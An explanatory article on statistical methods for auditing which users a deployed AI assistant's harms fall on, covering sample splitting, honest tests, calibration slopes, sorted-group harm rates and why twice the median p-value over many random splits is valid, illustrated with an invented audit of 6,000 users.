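# Testing which users a model's harms fall on: sample splitting and median p-values for subgroups found by machine learning

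## Why does a subgroup found by searching need a separate test?

Auditors of a deployed AI model usually start by reading a sample of its outputs and calculating what share were wrong or harmful. This average doesn't show which users were harmed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of users that includes students with homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for mental health support and non-native speakers translating text. A single error rate may fit none of them well, so auditors also break the results down by kind of user. They can compare groups chosen beforehand, or they can have a machine-learning program search the usage data for the users among whom harm is concentrated. The search may find a group that nobody had considered, but it may also find one whose high rate of harm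 is an accident of the sample, and the two look the same in the data that was searched.

Economists face this problem in randomized trials when they ask whether a treatment helps some people more than others. One method is to split the data at random, search for a group in one part and test it in the other, then repeat this with many random splits and take the median p-value. Whether auditors of AI models can use this method depends on several things, the first being the reason for splitting the data.

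### An audit of 6,000 users

In an invented example, an auditor draws 6,000 users of an assistant at random, and one conversation at random from each. Reviewers mark 300 of the conversations, or 5%, as harmful. Each user's *harm label* is 1 if their conversation was marked harmful and 0 if it was not. The auditor also knows 40 yes/no attributes of every user, all recorded before the conversation, such as whether the user writes in a second language or connects by phone. Each attribute applies to half the users, and the attributes are unrelated to one another. A *subgroup* is any set of users that such attributes define, such as the roughly 1,500 second-language writers who connect by phone.

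Suppose that 6.5% of those 1,500 users had a harmful conversation, against 4.5% of the other 4,500. Analysts usually use a *p-value* to judge whether chance could explain a gap like this. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis under test. Here the hypothesis is that the group and everyone else run the same risk, and the p-value for a group harmed this much more is about 0.001. By convention, a result is called significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When no real difference exists, a sound test with that cut-off still gives a significant result 5% of the time, which is called a *false positive*.

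A 95% *confidence interval* gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well, here about 0.7 to 3.4 points. The 95% means that if the procedure were validly applied many times, 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

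Both tools rest on the assumption, stressed by Greenland and colleagues, that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. This assumption holds, and 0.001 is strong evidence, if the auditor asked about second-language phone users before looking at any data, but it fails if the auditor looked through every pair of attributes and reported the worst one.

### What the search does to the gap

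Forty attributes make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Suppose the expected harm is the same whatever a user's attributes (the *homogeneity null*). Each of the 780 tests still has a 5% chance of coming out significant, so an average of 39 will. This average doesn't depend on how the groups overlap, because expected counts add up even when the tests are related.

The worst pair will look bad indeed. The standard error of the gap between 1,500 users and the other 4,500 is

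√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/1,500 + 1/4,500)) ≈ 0.0065,

or 0.65 percentage points. The largest of 780 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, and 3.2 × 0.65 is 2.1 points. In users, that is about 98 harmful conversations where 75 were to be expected: 6.5% in the group and 4.5% outside it. These are the figures of the second-language phone users above. The search produces them, p-value and all, from data in which no group is worse off than any other. (The 780 gaps are not quite independent, since two pairs can share an attribute and therefore users. The overlap brings the expected maximum down a little.)

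Even when a difference between subgroups is real, an auditor who finds it by searching will tend to overstate its size. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) illustrates this with a simple rule that splits a population in two only if the observed difference in average outcomes exceeds a threshold. The observed difference is correct on average across all samples, but too large on average across the samples that pass the threshold, because samples in which chance increased the difference are more likely to pass.

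Searching pairs of attributes is a small search by current standards. A *flexible learner* is a program that finds from the data which attributes matter and how they combine. The simplest example is a decision tree. To grow one, the program tries every attribute, divides the users on the one that best separates high harm from low, and repeats this within each part. Three divisions deep, a tree over 40 attributes can end in any of 79,040 different groups. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. *How causal machine learning can leverage marketing strategies* analyzed a coupon campaign by drawing 2,000 random half-samples and growing a tree on each, looking for the divisions that made the effect of the coupons differ most. Applied to harm labels, a forest gives every user a *harm score*, which predicts from the user's attributes how likely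 that user is to be harmed. The auditor can then rank users by score, but nobody can readily count how many groups the program in effect compared to produce the scores.

The best-known example of what such a search can find comes from medicine. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes ISIS-2, a trial in about 17,000 patients that showed conclusively that aspirin saves lives after a suspected heart attack. There were 804 vascular deaths with aspirin and 1,016 without. The investigators then divided the patients into just 12 groups, by astrological sign, and combined the two signs with the least promising results. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, so the drug appeared to do nothing for them.

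In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) ran 17 machine-learning methods on two trials of aspirin for stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. The methods estimated differences in aspirin's effect between patients from training data, but these differences did not carry over to test data, even from the same trial. Someone who looked only at the training data would have concluded that many patients should be treated differently. Stroke patients may still respond differently to aspirin, but its average benefit in these trials was small, around ten fewer deaths or recurrent strokes per 1,000 patients, which makes such differences hard to detect.

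### Naming the groups in advance

The older remedy is to forbid the search. The analyst writes down which groups to compare before seeing any outcomes, which keeps the p-value valid. According to *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require trials to specify their subgroups this way, and economists have begun to file analysis plans as well. Subgroup analysis is common in economics, where 76 of 189 randomized trials published in leading journals since 2006 reported at least one.

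The analyst gives up everything the plan left out. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe this as throwing away a large amount of potentially valuable information, and their experiment on childhood immunization in India shows why a plan may be hard to write. They committed to look for differences by gender and by village characteristics, but they had no theory about which characteristics would matter, so they could not name one or two. An auditor of a general-purpose assistant is likely to be worse off, because the reason for using a learner is that nobody knows where the failures are.

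Naming many groups, to be on the safe side, brings back the first problem. Peto allows that one prespecified subgroup, with a prediction of the direction of the difference, deserves somewhat more trust than the rest, but warns that protocols listing several can still give importantly wrong answers. Cancer researchers have often ignored that advice. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, counted 4,148 subgroup effects tested in 379 trials, only one of which corrected for the number of tests. Of the 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup, they rated 94 as having low or very low credibility and none as having high credibility. Such corrections, which a later section compares with sample splitting, require the auditor to know which groups were on the list, so they fail when someone looks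 at the results first and then chooses which group to test. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for checking medical-imaging models group by group, class that practice as a close relative of p-hacking, which means searching through analyses for one with a small p-value.

### Keeping back a test sample

The other remedy allows any search that does not use some of the data. The auditor divides the 6,000 users at random into a *discovery sample* of 3,000 and a *test sample* of 3,000, then runs the learner on the discovery sample only. The learner may try every pair, grow a forest or do anything else. The auditor writes down the group it found and only then compares harm rates in the test sample. A test on data that played no part in choosing the subgroup is an *honest test*.

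A separate test works because the discovery sample fixes the group, as if somebody had named it in advance, and the test users are a fresh random draw. If the homogeneity null is true, the chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 is therefore about 5% whichever group the learner picks, so it is also about 5% averaged over all possible discovery samples. This holds even if the learner is inaccurate or nobody understands how it works. In the running example, the worst pair in a discovery sample of 3,000 would look about 2.9 points worse than everyone else by chance alone, but its expected gap in the test sample is zero.

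The term "honest" comes from Athey and Imbens's work on trees. They call a model honest if it uses different information to choose its structure (here, the division into groups) and to estimate effects within that structure. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from trees that used the same data for both contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time. Honest versions of the same trees reached 89% to 90%. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) extends this condition to forests. Within each tree, an individual's outcome may help place the divisions or estimate the effect, but not both.

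Honesty can make a forest's predictions less accurate, and not everyone thinks it should be the default. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared honest and ordinary forests on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that the honest ones could need up to 27% more data to predict individual effects equally well. Honest forests have fewer observations for placing the divisions, so they more often miss the attribute that matters. This is a fair objection for someone who wants good predictions, but it matters less to an auditor who must convince a sceptic that a difference exists at all, because the sceptic already suspects that the estimate is inflated, and honesty guards against that.

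Their paper also contains a warning for auditors who use such software. The trees in a forest grow on overlapping parts of the data, so a user whose outcome one tree kept for estimation may have helped to place the splits in another. If an "honest" forest is fitted to all 6,000 users, its harm scores therefore depend on every user's harm label, and a test on those same users is not valid. The auditor still has to keep a test sample out of the whole forest.

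Splitting the sample weakens both the test and the search. A group named in advance and tested on all 6,000 users needs a gap of about 1.1 points to be significant in a one-sided test, while the same kind of group tested on 3,000 needs about 1.5. In the discovery sample, a real gap of two points in one pair would often be smaller than a chance gap of nearly three in another, and the auditor would then use the test sample to test the wrong users.

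### The luck of the draw

Splitting the data leaves smaller samples for training and testing, and *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) describes a further drawback, which is that different random splits can give widely different estimates. Suppose one pair shows a gap of 1.5 points among all 6,000 users. Even if the learner finds this pair every time, the gap in the test sample will vary from split to split, with a standard deviation of about two thirds of a point, depending on which of the harmed users land there. Since the cut-off is also about 1.5 points, only roughly half the splits will give a significant result, so two auditors with the same data and methods could publish opposite conclusions.

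In *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2023) reanalysed a trial of 890 vocational trainees in India, some of whom received information about prospective jobs. When only the random division of the data changed, the estimated effect on employment ranged from 9.4 percentage points at the 5th percentile to 13.1 at the 95th, a difference large enough to change whether the effect was statistically significant. The estimates varied this much even though each one pooled results from five parts of the data, with each part serving once as the test sample.

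An auditor can keep the results from influencing the choice of split by committing publicly to one split before seeing the outcomes. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this a clean solution in theory, if the commitment is credible. The answer is then valid, though it still depends partly on which split was drawn. Without the commitment, an auditor who wants a finding can redraw the split until one appears, and a developer who wants none can redraw until it disappears. Either would be searching again, over splits instead of subgroups. Taking the median p-value over many splits is an attempt to remove both the influence of a single draw and the incentive to redraw.

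### Where harm falls and where the model adds to it

Suppose a valid test is significant, and second-language phone users really have harmful conversations 8% of the time, against 4% for everyone else. That answers the *descriptive question* of which users the harms fall on. Which users the model harms more is a *causal question*, and it only makes sense when the model is compared with an alternative. Suppose the alternative is the previous version of the assistant, which had harm rates of 8% and 2% for the same two groups. The new model has then made no difference to the second-language phone users and has doubled the rate for everyone else. An auditor deciding where to send help would still focus on the second-language phone users, but one deciding whether to withdraw the new version should worry about everyone else.

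Each user has two potential outcomes, in the notation shared by Athey and Imbens and by Chernozhukov and colleagues: Y(1) with the model and Y(0) with the alternative. A descriptive audit compares the average of Y(1) between kinds of user, while a causal audit compares the average of Y(1) − Y(0). No one observes both outcomes for the same user, so the cleanest way to answer the causal question is to assign users at random to the model or the alternative and compare the two arms within each group. The choice of alternative also limits which harm labels can be used. If the alternative is no assistant at all, the label can't be "the answer was harmful", because users in that arm received no answer. The audit would need an outcome that exists in both arms, such as whether the user later took a wrong dose of a medicine.

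All 6,000 users in the example had the same assistant, so we can use their data to answer only the descriptive question. Economists developed the splitting method mainly for the causal question, which is harder, but the case for an honest test is the same for both. Athey and Imbens made that case first for averages of an outcome, then for effects.

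## What can be tested once a learner has ranked users by predicted harm?

When a search ends in one pair of attributes, an honest test only has to compare the harm rate among users with that pair to everyone else's. A forest instead gives each of the 3,000 users in the test sample a harm score, so the auditor must decide what to test about those scores. Chernozhukov and colleagues think the data are too limited to test whether every score is correct, so that users with a score of 11% really run an 11% risk. They built their method for randomized trials around coarser questions.

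### Why not test the whole pattern?

What an economist would most like to learn from a trial is the *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE), the average effect on people with a given set of attributes Z:

s₀(Z) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z].

Its counterpart in the audit is h(Z) = E[Y | Z], the expected harm label of users with attributes Z. Forty yes/no attributes make 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and the auditor has 6,000 users, so almost certainly no two of them match on all forty.

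A learner gets around this by assuming that similar users run similar risks, but that assumption alone helps little when there are many attributes. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a 1982 result by the statistician Charles Stone. If the truth is a smooth function of d continuous attributes, with p bounded derivatives, the worst-case error of any method shrinks no faster than N^(−p/(2p + d)) as the number of people N grows. With p = 1 and d = 40, the exponent is −1/42, so halving the error could take 2⁴² times as many users, which is more than four trillion. If the number of attributes grows even as fast as log N, the error need not approach zero at all, which means that no *consistent* estimator exists.

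Learners often still predict well, because the truth is often simple. Perhaps only three of the 40 attributes matter. But nobody can confirm that from the data, and confidence intervals are harder to obtain than good predictions. Wager and Athey's forests give an interval for each individual's effect, but the theory covers only a small, fixed number of attributes. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the framework paper, adds that theorists typically prove that some setting of a learner works without saying which, while practitioners use whatever settings their software picks.

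Their solution is to treat the learner's output, S(Z), as a *proxy* for the truth, one that may be biased, noisy or even unrelated to it. The analyst fixes the proxy, uses it to define a few coarse features of the truth, and estimates those features on the test sample.

### Slope, group rates and profile

Chernozhukov and colleagues define three such features. In the table, G₁ to G_K are groups of people ordered by score, such as fifths, and g is any list of characteristics.

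| | For treatment effects | For harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Best linear predictor (BLP): β₂ = Cov(s₀(Z), S(Z)) / Var(S(Z)) | *Calibration slope*: Cov(Y, S(Z)) / Var(S(Z)) |
| Group averages | Sorted group average treatment effects (GATES): γₖ = E[s₀(Z) ∣ Gₖ] | *Sorted-group harm rates*: E[Y ∣ Gₖ] |
| Characteristics | Classification analysis (CLAN): E[g ∣ G₁] and E[g ∣ G_K] | *Group profile*: the same two averages |

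The right-hand column adapts a method that Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for treatment effects and applied only to those. The conclusion of their paper extends the method to any quantity for which the analyst has an unbiased signal, meaning a variable whose average, given the attributes, equals that quantity. Their examples are all causal, but a harm label is a simpler case, since h(Z) is defined as the label's average given the attributes.

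The auditor can estimate the slope of h(Z) on the score S without observing h(Z), by regressing the 3,000 harm labels in the test sample on their scores. This works because the label Y differs from h(Z) only by noise that averages zero for every set of attributes. The score depends only on the attributes, so the noise is uncorrelated with the score and Cov(Y, S) = Cov(h(Z), S). The harm rate of each group is the plain mean of its labels. Neither calculation needs a treatment or weights.

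In the earlier case, second-language phone users have a harm rate of 8% and everyone else 4%. If a learner finds this group but exaggerates the difference, with scores of 11% and 3%, then an 8-point difference in score corresponds to a 4-point difference in harm, and the calibration slope is 0.5. Multiplying each score's distance from the average score of 5% by this slope corrects the scores to 8% and 4%, the true harm rates.

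A slope of 1 means that differences in score match differences in harm on average. A slope of zero can mean either that harm doesn't vary with the attributes or that it does and the learner missed the pattern, and the test can't distinguish the two. A significantly positive slope is evidence both that harm varies and that the score tracks some of the variation. If the learner gives every user the same score, Var(S) is zero and the slope is undefined, and the auditor can safely record a p-value of 1.

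Forests give finer scores than this, and harm rates for each fifth of the ranking are easier to read than a slope. The auditor may use the test users' scores to set the boundaries between the fifths, but not their harm labels. Suppose the 600 users with the highest scores include 450 second-language phone users, and the 600 with the lowest scores include 60. The expected harm rates are 7.0% and 4.4%, so the *concentration gap*, the difference between them, is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. The true difference between second-language phone users and everyone else is 4 points. The test is valid, but it measures how much harm differs between the top and bottom of this particular ranking, and an imperfect ranking makes that difference smaller.

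The group profile describes who is in those two groups. Here, it might show that second-language writers make up 88% of the top fifth and 30% of the bottom fifth, that the figures for phone users are similar, and that each of the other 38 attributes appears in about 50% of both groups. Because the profile lists attributes one at a time, it doesn't show that the harm depends on a combination of them. A later section covers what such a profile can and can't establish.

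An auditor can compare learners by β₂² × Var(S), which is largest for the score most closely correlated with the truth. The exaggerated scores of 11% and 3% do as well on this measure as perfect ones, because a linear fit can correct a score's scale, though not the order in which it ranks users. Choosing the learner that does best in the test sample would be another search, however. Chernozhukov and colleagues see no problem if one learner is clearly better than the rest. They report the range covered by both confidence intervals if two learners are nearly tied, and note that a reader who picks between the two after seeing the results needs a stricter correction. An auditor can avoid the issue by using only the discovery sample to choose the learner.

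### Near relatives in tests of calibration

Nobody seems to have published a method with all three features for harm labels, but statisticians who check risk predictions have come close. A risk model is *calibrated* if about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the event. A patient's *residual* is their outcome minus the predicted probability. For a model that predicts 5% for every user of the assistant, the residual is the harm label minus 5%. This model is calibrated for every kind of user exactly when the homogeneity null is true. The audit can therefore use calibration tests, provided the auditor accounts for the 5% being an estimate.

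Zhang, Ding and Yang (2019), in *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?*, use one part of the data to find groups in which a classifier's predictions are furthest off. They then add up the residuals within each group in the other part, divide each total by the standard deviation expected if the classifier were correct, and sum the squares. This amounts to a test of sorted groups. Their theory needs the first part to be much larger than the second because they also fit the classifier on the first part, and its estimation error could otherwise be mistaken for a defect. This problem doesn't arise in an audit of a finished assistant, because the auditor doesn't fit the model.

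*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes an even more closely related test. Feng and colleagues criticize earlier tests that relate predicted to observed residuals across the whole population, as a slope does, because they miss small subgroups. They also criticize tests that sort people into bins, because the result can depend heavily on the number of bins. The audit's sorted groups can also obscure a small subgroup. If 150 of the 3,000 test users had a harm rate of 14% and the rest had a rate of 4.5%, the top fifth would show a rate of only about 7% even with a perfect ranking, because it would also include 450 users with the lower rate.

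Feng and colleagues instead rank the test users by predicted residual, keep a running total of the actual residuals weighted by the predicted ones, and use the total's highest point as the test statistic. The position of this peak indicates how large the badly served group is, so the auditor doesn't have to fix its size beforehand. They simulate outcomes from the model's own probabilities to find out how high the peak would rise by chance, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% in samples of any size. They also let several learners compete, because random forests did poorly at finding what a tree-based risk model had missed, and this reduces power only slightly. An auditor who suspects that harm falls on a few percent of users has good reason to prefer this test to a comparison of fifths.

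Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, group people instead of ranking them. They train a forest to predict the outcome in a discovery sample, group people who fall in the same leaf in many of its trees, and compare the average prediction error across these "pockets" in a separate audit sample. The forest never uses the audited model's errors, so the same pockets can be used to test several models, but they may miss errors that are unrelated to the outcome. They also compare demographic groups within each pocket, which separates two situations that a harm score combines. Second-language writers might suffer more harm because they more often ask about medicines, where the assistant does badly for everyone, or because it answers the same question worse for them.

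### When users are randomized between two versions

For the causal question, suppose the auditor assigns each user by coin toss to the new version of the assistant (D = 1) or the old one (D = 0). As before, the harm rate for second-language phone users is 8% under both versions, and for everyone else it is 4% under the new version and 2% under the old. The new version's effect is therefore zero for second-language phone users and 2 percentage points for everyone else, but these effects cannot be read from any single label.

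The *Horvitz–Thompson transform* turns the label into an unbiased signal of the effect. The auditor multiplies each label by

H = (D − p(Z)) / (p(Z)(1 − p(Z))),

where p(Z) is the probability of getting the new version. With a coin toss, H is +2 for the new version and −2 for the old. Among second-language phone users, Y × H averages ½ × 2 × 8% − ½ × 2 × 8% = 0, and among everyone else ½ × 2 × 4% − ½ × 2 × 2% = 2 points. Those are the true effects. In general E[YH | Z] = s₀(Z), so YH can take the place of Y in the slope and the group averages.

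The new signal is much noisier than the label. If 5% of conversations are harmful in both arms, the label has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. YH is +2 or −2 for 5% of users and zero for the rest, so its variance is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The causal audit would therefore need about four times as many users for the same precision. Most of the added variance is unavoidable because the audit compares two half-sized arms, but some comes from the level of harm that both arms share. That part is small when harm is rare, but it makes up half of YH's variance when the outcome occurs half the time.

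To remove the avoidable noise, Chernozhukov and colleagues use a weighted regression in the test sample:

Y = α₀′X₁ + α₁(D − p(Z)) + α₂(D − p(Z))(S − E[S]) + error,

with weights 1/(p(Z)(1 − p(Z))). X₁ contains a constant, terms in p(Z), and the learner's prediction B(Z) of the outcome without the treatment, which needn't be accurate. The coefficient α₁ equals the average effect, and α₂ equals the slope β₂. To get the group averages, the analyst replaces the last two terms with D − p(Z) multiplied by an indicator for each group. The weights matter only if the probability of treatment varies between people. The analysis in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a field experiment, drops them for that reason.

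The estimate of α₂ can have the wrong sign if p(Z) isn't subtracted from D. In the example with harm scores of 11% and 3%, the effect is zero for the high scorers and 2 points for the low scorers, so the slope of the effect on the score is (0 − 2)/(11 − 3) = −0.25. An ordinary regression of the label on D and D × (S − E[S]) gives +0.5. It fits a single constant to everyone on the old version, so the coefficient on D × (S − E[S]) picks up all the variation in harm among users of the new version, including differences that already existed under the old one. Subtracting p(Z) prevents this because D − p(Z) averages zero for every set of attributes, so differences that exist under both versions can't affect α₂.

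In the example, the users with the highest harm scores are the ones to whom the new version added no harm, so a causal audit needs its own score. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend training the learner directly on the effect, by minimizing the squared error in regressions like the one above. In their illustrations with forests and neural networks, this cut the error by 21% to 44%.

If the harm label depends on a single answer, software auditors can run both versions on the same recorded prompt and observe the difference, an option medical researchers lack. This doesn't work for long conversations, in which the user's next message depends on the last answer. With 5% harm under each version, the variance of the difference is at most 0.1, half that of YH, and it is lower if the same prompts tend to fail both times. In *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017), Chouldechova and G'Sell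 compared two classifiers on the same people in this way, one of them COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. They grew a tree to find subgroups in which the racial gap in false positives differed most between the two classifiers. Because the tree splits at each step on the attribute with the smallest p-value, those p-values can't also serve as a valid test of the subgroups it finds.

*RAISE* (2026), which studies how much individual users gain when a system obtains an extra signal from a language model, uses a method closer to the sorting described here. It groups users by predicted gain within held-out parts of the data. On one dataset, the top group gained more than the bottom group in only two of the five parts, about what a random ranking would produce.

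### A placebo and a vaccination campaign

Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a treatment with no effect to show how easily a learner can predict differences that don't exist. They generated 1,000 people with a single attribute, which strongly affected the outcome, and split them evenly into two samples. A random forest trained on one half predicted effects that varied with the attribute. The slope estimated in the other half shrank these predictions towards the true value of zero, which cut their error by 68%, and the test didn't reject the hypothesis of no effect. Over 1,000 repetitions, the error fell by 65% on average. When the effect did vary, the correction cut the error by only 18%. An auditor's learner has 40 attributes to work with, rather than the one used here.

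The simulation results don't include the test's false positive rate, but there is some evidence from a similar test in Imai and Li's *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022). That test also sorts people by predicted effect and doesn't require the predictions to be consistent or unbiased. Hou and Fernández-Loría applied it to forests fitted to 200 benchmark datasets with no real variation in effects, and it gave a false positive in 1.5% of them, well below the nominal 5%.

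The main application is the immunization experiment in Haryana, India. Chernozhukov and colleagues compared 25 villages that received the full programme of small incentives, text-message reminders and local "ambassadors" with 78 that received none of these. The outcome was the number of young children per month who got the measles vaccine, the last in the schedule. The learners were given 36 characteristics of each village. The results are medians over 250 random splits, each with a third of the data as the test sample.

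On average, the programme raised vaccinations by about 2.8 per village per month, from a base of 7.3. Elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors, produced the best scores. Their slope was 1.05, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.26, so they needed almost no correction. In the fifth of villages with the highest predicted effect, the programme raised vaccinations by 13.2 a month, from a base of 2.4. In the lowest fifth, it reduced them by 8.0, from a base of 12.6. A neural network gave similar results, with an increase of 11.2 in the highest fifth and a decrease of 6.6 in the lowest.

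The profile showed that the programme worked best where immunization had been low. In the top fifth, 13% of older children had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, against 24% in the bottom fifth. Only measures of earlier immunization differed consistently between the two groups with both learners. The authors suggest that payments and social pressure may have discouraged parents who were already motivated, but they warn that earlier immunization could be a proxy for another characteristic.

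The result is impressive, and the average would have hidden it completely. But the test samples were small. If the splits kept villages whole, each fifth of a test sample contained about seven villages, of which perhaps two had received the programme. Modenesi and colleagues do not test any subgroup of patients drawn from fewer than 15 hospitals, because the usual standard errors become unreliable with so few clusters. The reported intervals for the top and bottom fifths may therefore be too narrow.

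The result is also not typical. In many other applications known to Chernozhukov and colleagues, effects seemed to vary with some characteristic of interest, but the method found no systematic difference. They can't say whether the original pattern was a fluke or the sample was too small to confirm it. Auditors can expect the same uncertainty when a test is not significant.

### Honest forests and honest tests

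Software for causal forests often has a setting called "honesty", which is easily confused with an honest test. The setting applies the condition from *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* within each tree, using only the discovery sample. It changes the scores but doesn't affect whether the later test is valid.

An auditor can therefore choose between an honest and an ordinary forest based only on which ranks users better. Ordinary forests exaggerate differences, but Hou and Fernández-Loría argue that they less often miss the attribute that matters. The exaggeration does little damage in an audit because the auditor can measure and correct it with the calibration slope, while no later step can recover a missed attribute.

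This favors the ordinary forest when the signal is strong. But where the signal was weakest, honest forests matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 7% less data, and audits of rare harms probably have weak signals too. In the running example, the attributes account for only 0.6% of the variance in harm labels, even though one group has twice the risk of everyone else.

Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend honest forests for hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and separate, ordinary forests for deciding whom to target. That advice is sensible for someone who relies on the forest's own intervals, but an auditor with a test sample doesn't rely on them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, for example, trains a causal forest on one set of participants and enters the forest's predictions into a regression on another set. Ordinary regression inference is then valid for that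 split, whichever kind of forest made the predictions.

A forest of either kind may be the wrong learner for a signal this weak. In 496 of the 7,500 benchmark datasets, neither kind passed the test for varying effects, and most of those 496 had weak signals. Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest that simpler methods may do better in such cases. A simpler method also did better in the Indian trial. Of the four learners that Chernozhukov and colleagues compared, elastic net came first on both measures of fit and the random forest came last.

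## What does the median p-value over many random splits guarantee?

The concentration gap and the calibration slope each have a valid p-value, but it depends on which random split was drawn. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis on many splits and report medians. Because all the splits use the same users, their p-values are related, and the median of related p-values is not necessarily a valid p-value.

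### The procedure

With the settings that Chernozhukov and colleagues used for the Indian trial, an audit would run as follows:

1. Divide the 6,000 users at random into a discovery sample of 4,000 and a test sample of 2,000.
2. Train the learner on the discovery sample and give each test user a harm score.
3. In the test sample, estimate the concentration gap, with a confidence interval and a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the gap is zero. Do the same for the calibration slope.
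4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with a new random division, 250 times in all.
5. For each feature, report the median estimate, the median p-value, and the interval that runs from the median lower end to the median upper end.

Testing on half the data instead of a third made little difference to their results.

This invented example uses only five splits to show the arithmetic. Each fifth of the test sample now has 400 users, so the gap between the top and bottom fifths has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

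| Split | Concentration gap (points) | One-sided p-value | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.07 | −0.3 to 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 to 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.21 | −1.3 to 3.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.004 | 1.6 to 6.6 |
| Median | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.2 to 5.2 |

All the medians come from split 3 because the example uses the same standard error throughout. In real data the standard errors differ, so the medians can come from different splits. The question is whether the auditor may call 0.04 significant.

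### Why twice the median is a valid p-value

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009) called a result's dependence on the split a "p-value lottery". Chernozhukov and colleagues credit them with first proposing the median p-value, for regressions in which one part of the data selects the variables and the other tests them.

Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining exchangeable p-values*, trace the mathematics to a 1978 result by Bernhard Rüger. If you have K p-values for the same hypothesis, the k-th smallest multiplied by K/k is a valid p-value, however the K tests depend on one another. With k = 1, this is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With k equal to half of K, it is twice the median. Rüschendorf proved in 1982 that twice the average is also valid, and Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, note that no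 factor smaller than 2 is enough in general. The five p-values above average 0.069, so that rule gives 0.14.

The proof for the median is short. Suppose the gap is truly zero in every split. Each split then has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value at or below 0.025. Let F be the share of splits in which this happens for a particular set of 6,000 users. Averaged over all the sets of users that the auditor might have drawn, F is at most 2.5%, because expected shares add up even when the splits are related. How often can F reach one half? If it did so in more than 5% of data sets, those data sets alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which is impossible. This is an instance of Markov's inequality. For any significance level α, with F now the share of p-values at or below α/2,

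P(F ≥ 1/2) ≤ E[F] / (1/2) ≤ (α/2) / (1/2) = α.

If the median is at or below α/2, at least half of the p-values are too, so F ≥ 1/2. The chance that twice the median is at or below α is therefore at most α.

The argument makes no assumption about the learner, the number of splits or the overlap between them, although any two test samples of 2,000 share about 667 users. It needs only a valid p-value from each split. In the example, the doubled median is 0.08, which is not significant. (With an odd number of splits, Rüger's factor is a little below 2. For five it is 5/3, which gives 0.067.)

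### Can the auditor skip the doubling?

The bound allows the undoubled median to give false positives 10% of the time instead of 5%. That would require a very strange pattern, with half of the splits significant in one data set out of ten and none significant in the other nine.

This does not happen in two simple cases. If every split gave the same p-value, the median would equal it and the false-positive rate would be exactly 5%. If the p-values were independent, the median of five would be 0.05 or below in only 0.12% of data sets, and the median of 250 would almost never be that low. Chernozhukov and colleagues discuss both cases and credit the result for independent tests to DiCiccio, DiCiccio and Romano (2020). Random splits of one data set fall between these cases because their p-values are related but not identical.

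Chernozhukov and colleagues state what they can prove as a theorem in two parts. The first part assumes *approximate normality*: in a random split, the estimate minus the true value, divided by the standard error, follows roughly a standard normal distribution. If p is the median p-value and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(2p < α) ≤ α + o(1),

where o(1) is an error that vanishes as the samples grow. This is the bound proved above, for p-values that are only approximately valid. The second part adds a *median concentration* condition, which says that the median of the test statistics over all splits is no more likely to be extreme than the statistic from one split. The factor of 2 then disappears, and P(p < α) ≤ α + o(1), for levels α below 1/4.

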